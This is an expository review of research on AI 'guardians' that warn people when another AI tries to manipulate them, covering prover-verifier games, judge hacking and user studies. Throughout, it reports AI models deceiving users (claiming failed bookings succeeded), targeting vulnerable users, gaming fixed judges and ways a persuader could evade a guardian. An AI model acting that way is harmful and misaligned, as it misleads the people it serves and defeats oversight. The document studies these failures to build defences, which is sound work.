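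Nobody had trained the models against these evaluators. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests in a benchmark, but its wrong programs also passed the three to five tests that evaluators wrote themselves. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and every test the evaluator wrote. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but models of that kind usually failed the first test the evaluator wrote. A persuader may therefore get past a guardian it was never trained against, if that guardian has the same weaknesses as the checker used in training.

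When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the model's accuracy rose and its wrong answers misled people far less often. They also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe. A similar probe had scored 99.3% on a model with a deliberately planted fault, but theirs did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that their model didn't represent its programs as wrong, so the probe would have had nothing to detect.

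### Using a second model to screen the training data

A developer might try to prevent this by having another AI system remove the bad examples before training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users who gave a chatbot a thumbs up or thumbs down. Their main model was Llama 3 8B, also a small model from 2024, and they found similar behaviour in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

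In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove from the training data those it considered harmful. This stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking by, for instance, asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in such weather.

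The chatbot wasn't rewarded for getting past the screen. GPT-4o-mini removed the obvious lies but missed the subtler steering, and users' approval then reinforced what was left. The remark about the weather is hard to object to because it may be true and a considerate friend might make it. A guardian with the booking tool's log would see at once that a booking attempt had failed and that the chatbot hadn't mentioned it.

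Screening worked better in other settings, such as conversations where users wanted encouragement for drug use or theft. The researchers tried four versions of the screen, including one with written principles and one with a five-point scale, and none was consistently best. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

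The chatbot also learned which users to target. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it gave them that encouragement and gave the others sensible advice. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with the targeted users. A guardian that belongs to one of these users would read the conversations the auditor might miss, but it would still have to recognize what is wrong with them.

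### Training the verifier in turn

In both of those studies, the checker stayed the same while the other model adapted. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, let both sides adapt. At OpenAI, they trained a large "prover" to write solutions to grade-school maths problems and a much smaller "verifier" to judge them, both from the GPT-4 family. Each round had two phases:

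1. The verifier sees correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover practises two roles against this verifier. In the helpful role it tries to write convincing correct solutions, and in the sneaky role it tries to write convincing wrong ones.

Suppose the verifier gives a correct solution a score 2 points above the average for that problem. The prover gains 2 points if it is in the helpful role and loses 2 if it is in the sneaky role. A wrong solution with the same score reverses these rewards. The prover loses 1 point in either role for any solution that scores below average, so it gains only from convincing solutions that are correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role.

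The researchers then added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and restarted both models from their original state, so the verifier in each round learned from the tricks of all the earlier provers.

The sneaky prover needed more training in each successive round to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The researchers trained separate attackers with three different rewards to test the verifier further. After the first round, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier whose initial training had used a hundredth of the prover's computation. When the verifier had used a thousandth, two kinds of attack continued to work until round 4. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model.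 The researchers note that poor settings could also explain the failures with the smallest and largest verifiers.

This is some of the best evidence that a much weaker checker can resist an adaptive attacker. However, the attacker might have succeeded with more than 8,000 steps, and the checker had all the information it needed to judge a solution.

The prover was less accurate as a result. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. Kim and Lee found a larger loss with smaller models, 22.3% compared with 57.0%. They then had one model solve the problem and trained a second to rewrite the solution so that the verifier could check it. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, so the loss seems avoidable. They did not test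 whether people found these solutions easier to check.

Both methods need problems with known answers. Without them, the verifier cannot learn which solutions deserve high scores, and nobody can tell whether a convincing solution should count for the helpful prover or the sneaky one. To train a guardian, a developer could invent funds with known payoffs and fees and tell a test broker which one to push. The developer would then know whether each recommendation was good for the client, but not whether an appeal to guilt was unfair. What the guardian learned also might not carry over to real brokers. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single set of problems and did not test whether the verifier's skill carried over to other subjects.

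The researchers also controlled both models. A company that wants to sell a high-fee fund has little reason to reward its broker for being easy to check, so a guardian's developer may be able to train only the guardian. Whoever trains last also has an advantage. If the developer stops updating the guardian, a broker can keep looking for weaknesses in the last version.

### Fixed AI judges in recent experiments

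More recent work confirms that a fixed judge becomes less reliable when another model trains against it. In Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters trained on school maths problems, and their reward came from a judge that couldn't see the right answers. These are results for the smaller model:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
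|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

No combination of model and judge improved accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points. The judge wasn't always the reason, since the smaller model didn't clearly improve even when its reward came from the true answers. With that reward, the larger model improved by 5.4 points.

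Wang asked whether the capability gap determines how badly a judge is fooled. The judge's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones was a better predictor, and in two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over the model it was checking was fooled sooner. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they checked, so the results don't show what happens to a guardian much weaker than the broker. They do show that judges of similar size can differ greatly in how well they hold up when a model is trained against them.

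In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller, weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge's approval kept rising, while the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. An even weaker judge failed sooner.

The researchers then trained the same model to both write and criticize solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that for much longer. With true answers as the reward, it reached 77.3%. The critic kept learning along with the solver, which apparently made up for the judge's inability to learn. A client could similarly rely on a guardian that adapts, although this critic, too, was as capable as the solver.

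The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a length limit, its criticisms became much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of 150 words or less prevented this but left less room for careful explanation. A guardian whose developer rewards it for changing clients' minds could similarly learn to exploit them and become a second persuader.

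### Private guardians and several guardians

Keeping a guardian private would stop a broker from testing drafts on a copy and would hide the guardian's particular weaknesses. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation.

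This protection is limited, because a broker can learn from its sales. If it has 100,000 conversations a day with clients who use the same guardian, and 1% of its manipulative messages get through, it may see up to 1,000 successes a day. Its owner can train it on those without ever seeing a warning. The owner can also install any guardian sold to the public. The guardian's developer could limit how many messages each account can check, and could update the guardian often, but every update needs new, correctly identified examples of manipulation.

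Another option is to use several guardians. If three guardians each miss 1% of drafts independently, only one draft in a million gets past all of them. But if they all miss the same drafts, the broker still needs only about 100 tries. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a good deal of overlap. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote answers to school maths problems, judged them itself, and trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had played no part in the training:

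| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the judge used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

If their errors had been independent, the three judges in the last row would have unanimously accepted only 24% of the wrong answers before training (0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76). The accuracy was low because Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, the gap between the judge's approval rate and the model's actual accuracy was much smaller, about 9 to 13 points.

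Yue and Vance found that judges also overlap in the opposite kind of error, rejecting correct answers. A strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The model it trained then answered "I don't know" to 98% of new questions of this kind, although it could answer them before training. A majority vote of five judges did nearly as much damage, because the judges made the same mistake. Guardians from different companies may therefore add less protection than their number suggests. Guardians would probably share fewer errors if they checked different records, such as a list of fees and a copy of the contract.

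A guardian has to read the persuader's text, so the text can influence the guardian as well as the client. Zhou's results suggest a partial defence. When told to recompute the answer and compare, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but it accepted only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was shown. The judge did not become easier to fool when this second procedure was the training reward. A guardian could do the same by choosing a fund from the payoff table before it opens the broker's messages.

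A judge that works independently in this way accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems alone, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. A guardian that could solve only half of a client's problems would protect the client much less, and would also object to about half of the broker's correct answers. A guardian needs to be good at the client's problem, but it doesn't need to be as persuasive as the broker.

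## An experiment with weaker AI advisors that warn users of manipulation

The choice between funds was one of four decisions that Wachowiak and colleagues used to test a guardian on people. In their May 2026 preprint, a study of 120 participants, an AI persuader with a hidden goal steered participants to its target decision 65.4% of the time. That fell to 30.4% when a guardian also sent the participants private notes. But when an honest assistant replaced the persuader, adding the guardian made good outcomes 8.6 percentage points less common.

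### Results in the four decisions

In each task, the persuader wanted the participant to choose the worse option. The researchers published examples of the guardian's notes, paraphrased here:

| Task | What the persuader wanted | A correct warning | A false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | The fund that earned it the most in fees | Stick to your calculation of expected value | The broker keeps emphasizing Anchor |
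| File access | Access to all of the participant's personal files | A website project doesn't need this | Reading the whole website folder is too much for finding one picture or text file |
| Board pitch | The riskier of two plans | Your colleague is using guilt and peer pressure | Your colleague is steering you away from the risky plan by listing obstacles |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate, a former colleague | The other party is stirring up fear and hasn't given the evidence you asked for | The other party raised doubts about your candidate just after you chose one |

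Besides the 45-point drop in the investment task, the guardian made a statistically significant difference in the file-access and board-pitch tasks (p < 0.004 in all three). Chance could more easily explain the difference in the hiring task (p = 0.0985).

The guardian probably had the least to base its warnings on in the hiring task. The persuader played a member of a hiring committee and hid that it had once worked with the candidate it favoured. The guardian couldn't mention this because it never came up in the conversation. The participant also had to compare two candidates' profiles, and a warning about fear and pressure doesn't help much with that. In the investment task, by contrast, the guardian could tell the participant to recheck the arithmetic.

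This explanation is partly a guess. The guardian's note about guilt in the board-pitch task didn't point to any fact either, yet guardians helped there, perhaps because the risky plan had obvious drawbacks. The study is also too small to show that a guardian doesn't help in hiring.

In three of the four false positives, the advisor objected to the side an honest assistant was arguing for. The file-access note is easier to defend, because the participant could have shared two files instead of a folder with almost no inconvenience.

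### When a guardian does more good than harm

Whether the protection is worth the harm depends on how many assistants are hostile. Let *q* be that share, and suppose that preventing one manipulation is worth *L* times as much as spoiling one honest exchange costs. In 100 conversations, the guardian prevents 35.0*q* manipulations and spoils 8.6(1 − *q*) honest exchanges. It breaks even when 35.0*qL* = 8.6(1 − *q*), which gives

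*q* = 8.6 / (35.0*L* + 8.6)

The same formula can be applied to the results of the researchers' simulations, in which AI models played the clients. In these simulations, the guardian lowered the hostile persuader's success by 22.3 points and the honest assistant's by 14.8 points.

| Value of preventing one manipulation (*L*) | Break-even share, people | Break-even share, simulated clients |
|---|---|---|
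| 1 | 19.7% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.7% |

If 5% of assistants were hostile, the guardian would prevent about 17.5 manipulations and spoil about 82 honest exchanges in 1,000 conversations with people. It would be worth having only if each manipulation did at least 4.7 times as much harm as a spoiled exchange.

That condition is easy to meet when someone is about to hand over all their files but hard to meet when they are choosing between two novels, so a sensible user might turn the guardian on only for some decisions. The break-even share also depends on how effective the guardian remains. If a persuader learned to get past it and the protection fell from 35 points to 7, the break-even share for *L* = 10 would rise from 2.4% to 10.9%.

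The formula leaves out some effects that are hard to measure. People start to ignore repeated warnings, which a single session can't show. On the other hand, companies might use fewer hostile assistants if they expected clients to have guardians. The measured value of *q* would then be low partly because guardians were common, so a low value wouldn't show that clients don't need them.

### Weak, middling and strong guardians

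Wachowiak and colleagues built COAX-Bench, a set of 14 simulated decisions, to find out how capable a guardian needs to be. In one, a consultant with a hidden $2 million incentive urges a company to automate the work of 15 people. In another, a confined AI system asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. The researchers ran 16,212 conversations using models from seven families.

In the main comparisons, the persuader was the most capable model in a family and the client was a much smaller one. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to manipulate Claude Haiku 4.5. The guardian was the same model as the client, a model of intermediate capability from the same family, or the same model as the persuader.

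| Guardian | Persuader's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (same model as the client) | 13.5% |
| Middling | 12.8% |
| Strong (same model as the persuader) | 10.8% |

The weak guardian provided 21.2 points of protection, 89% of the 23.9 points the strong one provided. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026) but small compared with the benefit of having a weak guardian rather than none.

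The 14.8-point loss with honest assistants comes from a comparison in which the success rate of hostile assistants fell to 12.3%. That rate is almost exactly the average for the three kinds of guardian, so the comparison seems to combine them. It therefore doesn't show whether a stronger guardian raises fewer false alarms, which could matter more than the 2.7 points of extra protection.

The guardian labelled each note as medium or high risk. It sent more than twice as many high-risk notes about hostile persuaders as about honest assistants. If 5% of assistants are hostile and a high-risk note is exactly twice as likely with a hostile one, the note raises the probability that the assistant is hostile to only 9.5%. Medium-risk notes were more common with honest assistants, by 15 percentage points, so a client who received one should, if anything, have become slightly less suspicious.

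The researchers also mixed model families, testing small guardians on the most difficult pairs of persuader and client. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B best balanced stopping manipulation with leaving honest advice alone. Gemma 3 4B has only about 4 billion parameters and can run on an ordinary laptop, so a user wouldn't have to send private conversations to another company. As in Mini-Mafia, general capability was a poor predictor of which model would do best.

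All these comparisons of weak and strong guardians used simulated clients, who followed the guardian's advice far more closely than people did. The guardian had a similar effect on simulated and human clients only in the investment task. A person might ignore a vague note from a weak guardian but heed a well-argued one from a strong guardian. Capability would then matter more than it did in the simulations. Nobody has yet tested how weak and strong guardians differ in their effect on human clients.

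### What a guardian adds when it is no smarter than the client

The weak guardian was the same model as the client it protected, so it can't have helped by being more capable. But it had a separate job, which was to look for signs of manipulation without having to answer the persuader.

The researchers tried replacing the guardian with a sceptical prompt, which gave the client similar instructions to question whether claims were verifiable, watch for flattery and pressure, and delay a decision if unsure. The prompt worked about as well as some guardians but worse than several others. Some of a guardian's benefit therefore seems to come from reminding the client to pay attention, which takes almost no computation.

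In another test, the guardian could send only a fixed notice that the conversation was risky. The persuader's success was 23 points lower when the guardian could explain the problem and make a recommendation than when it could send only the notice. The content of the advice matters a great deal, at least for simulated clients.

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between what a model can judge and what it does. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, carried out tasks such as picking the best deal from four online listings, one of which was a scam. The older GPT-5 acted as an adviser that knew the right answer and either helped or misled them. Honest advice raised the models' success rate by 19.9 points on average, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6.

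The models could still tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average rating was −0.47 for actions recommended by a malicious adviser and 0.54 for those recommended by an honest one. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models failed because they trusted the adviser too readily, not because they couldn't evaluate the advice. This fits the warden results well, since a second copy of a model may detect manipulation that the first copy could have detected but didn't check for.

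Their remedy was to separate the evaluation from the conversation. One query extracts the adviser's recommended action. A second asks the model to rate this action without showing it the adviser's argument, and a third asks it to choose an action without any advice. A formula then compares λ, the current estimate of the adviser's usefulness, with τ, the model's own success rate on such tasks. If the recommended action differs from the model's own choice, the model follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ.

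Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and the second query gives the recommended action a rating of *v*. With the researchers' settings, λ becomes 0.5 + *v*²/4 if the rating is positive and 0.5 − *v*²/4 if it is negative. A typical rating for honest advice, 0.54, raises λ only to about 0.57. A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks by itself would use the advice only if the rating was above 0.89.

On average, the remedy restored 36.4 of the 40.6 points lost to malicious advice, but removed 17.2 of the 19.9 points gained from honest advice. The models ended up about 4 points below their unaided success rate with a malicious adviser and about 3 points above it with an honest one, so they would have done nearly as well by ignoring all advice. Reminding the models that advice could be manipulative restored 18.1 points of the loss and removed 15.6 points of the gain.

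Ignoring advice is a reasonable defence for someone who already succeeds on most tasks without it, but a client who can't judge funds on their own has much more to lose by ignoring it.

### Whether warnings work by making people suspicious

People may also become more careful after any reminder that an AI can manipulate. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments that tested a warning without an AI advisor. The 3,208 American participants discussed political questions with an AI model instructed to change their views. Before the conversation, some read a short text explaining that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present only one side of an issue.

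The warning reduced the AI's effect on participants' views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval: 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this did no better than the general warning. The general warning worked without anyone reading the conversation or finding a fault in it.

For comparison, the guardian lowered the persuader's success with people by 35 points, or about 54%. One figure concerns political attitudes and the other concerns decisions, but they leave open the possibility that a sentence at the start of the conversation would have produced much of the guardian's effect. Wachowiak and colleagues say they don't know whether people responded to the guardian's presence, its alerts or its advice.

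Indiscriminate suspicion could explain the human results, even though the guardian hurt honest assistants much less than hostile ones. Suppose that clients choosing alone pick the best fund 85% of the time, that an honest broker raises this to 94%, and that a hostile broker gets 65% of clients to choose its own fund. If a warning made every client ignore the broker, whether the broker was honest or hostile, the hostile broker's success would fall by at least 50 points, while good outcomes with the honest broker would fall by only 9.

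An experiment could separate the explanations by giving some people a fixed warning and others a guardian, with honest and hostile assistants in both groups. Orchinik and Rand had no honest assistant, so they couldn't measure how much good advice their warning caused people to reject. Their participants' general trust in AI didn't fall significantly, which is mildly reassuring.

Suspicion helps people only if they have something else to rely on. A person who distrusts a political argument can keep their existing opinion, and one who distrusts the broker can go back to the payoff table. The book buyers in the study by Salvi and colleagues had only the assistant's descriptions, which may be why the "Sponsored" labels barely protected them.

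No direct replication of the warden study seems to have appeared yet. The closest work, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), describes a browser tool that monitors a conversation and shows its warnings through an animated dog. A separate open-weight model checks each of the assistant's messages for five kinds of manipulation, including flattery, favouring a brand and slipping in content the user didn't ask for.

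150 people used an AI assistant to plan a trip and to research a work presentation. Both conversations included manipulation that the researchers had planned. Participants went along with 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the warning tool, and 53.7% when the tool warned them as soon as it detected possible manipulation.

The other three versions made no statistically significant difference. Two of them explained the manipulative tactics before the conversation, and one of these also required a written response. The third gave immediate warnings but required participants to write a response to each one. Participants in that group went along with 63.0% of the recommendations. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that advance explanations are useless.

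The 18-point reduction supports the warden study's main finding, though the effect is about half as large. It is weaker evidence about the capability gap, because Poonsiriwong and colleagues varied how the tool presented its warnings, not how capable it was.

Participants could also mark messages they found manipulative. Four out of five never marked any of the planted messages, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how aware of manipulation they reported being. The immediate warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation, so they would probably have been no safer once the tool was turned off.

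### Showing users the persuader's tactics

A guardian can also label each tactic as the persuader uses it. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that does this. It interrupts the user once, after the assistant's third reply, to warn that the assistant could be manipulative. From then on, it puts a small tag under each manipulative reply to label the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users can open the reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic's name and the hidden aim it may serve.

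The researchers had 488 people ask an AI assistant for advice on a topic they were unsure about, such as managing money. The assistant secretly tried to push them towards a harmful belief. Without the interface, participants moved an average of 15.3 points towards that belief on a 100-point scale. With it, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%.

This is a larger relative reduction than in the other experiments, but the interface didn't have to detect anything. Before each reply, the assistant recorded the tactic it was about to use and the hidden aim the tactic would serve. The interface took its labels from this plan, which was in effect a certificate of the manipulation.

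Smith and colleagues first tried using a language model to detect the tactics in the text. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49. The model's kappa with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance. The team gave up on this approach and describes building a reliable detector as an open problem.

The guardians in the warden study also had only the text, yet they protected people, probably because their task was easier. To protect the client in the investment task, a guardian only had to notice that the broker was arguing against a correct calculation, whereas naming a tactic correctly requires choosing among 17 overlapping categories that people interpret differently. A guardian may therefore be useful even if it can't say accurately how the manipulation works.

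More troubling, the accuracy of the tags may make little difference. Participants might have become just as wary if the interface had put the same tags under random replies. The experiment can't rule this out, because no group saw false tags or used the interface with an honest assistant. Participants who saw the tags rated the assistant as much less ethical and well-intentioned, and a few mistaken tags might lower an honest assistant's ratings in the same way.

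Even with the tags, about 40% of people's messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the assistant's motives. People far more often argued with what the assistant had said, for example by asking for evidence or explaining that the advice didn't suit their circumstances. Those who resisted more tended to change their beliefs less, though they may have been harder to persuade from the start.

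This is another reason for a guardian to suggest a question, such as what the funds' average returns are, instead of telling users what the assistant is trying to do.

### Stronger persuaders

Wachowiak and colleagues see their results as encouraging for the oversight of more capable models. The simulations partly support this. Replacing the strong guardian with the weak one raised the persuader's odds of success by a factor of only 1.29. If every further step of that size raised the odds by the same factor, a guardian would need to be almost six steps below the persuader before it gave no protection.

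But this calculation makes the guardian weaker, while the worry is that the persuader will get stronger. A small model that misses some of Claude Opus 4.6's arguments still faces a kind of manipulation that people already understand and have described in its instructions. A much more capable persuader might find an approach that isn't in those instructions and that no current model would recognize. Protection could then disappear suddenly rather than gradually. The study only tested gaps between models that existed by spring 2026, so it can't show whether this would happen.

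The persuaders in the simulations were also less dangerous than they could have been, because they were instructed to write only two to four sentences at a time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI persuaders lost their advantage over coached debaters under similar limits. A persuader that could make a long, detailed case might be harder for both the client and the guardian to deal with.

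Giving the persuader a profile of the client's personality and knowledge didn't help it significantly, with or without a guardian. The researchers suggest that current models may not be able to use such information well. If so, a better persuader might not have this weakness.

The persuader's published instructions don't mention the guardian. The simulated clients were told never to mention it, and the persuader couldn't see the guardian's notes. No one had trained the persuader against the guardian either, so it had no reason to avoid the guilt, urgency and persistence that the guardian was looking for. A persuader that had been told about the guardian could stick to calm, true statements and leave out whatever counted against its recommendation.

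Even then, the guardian in the investment task would have had a good defence, because the payoff table was enough to work out the best fund. Most of the other decisions in the benchmark can be worked out in a similar way. One client is buying software for a charity and needs only a $700 plan, but the salesperson recommends a $1,200 one. Another has to decide whether to release an AI model with three unresolved safety problems. In one version of a task about classified files, the client can identify an impostor by asking for a passcode that only the honest requester has.

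The researchers had to build the tasks this way because scoring them required a right answer. As a result, the client usually had the facts needed to resist, and the guardian mostly had to get the client to use them. The hiring task came closest to leaving out the important fact, and the guardian's benefit to people was least certain there.
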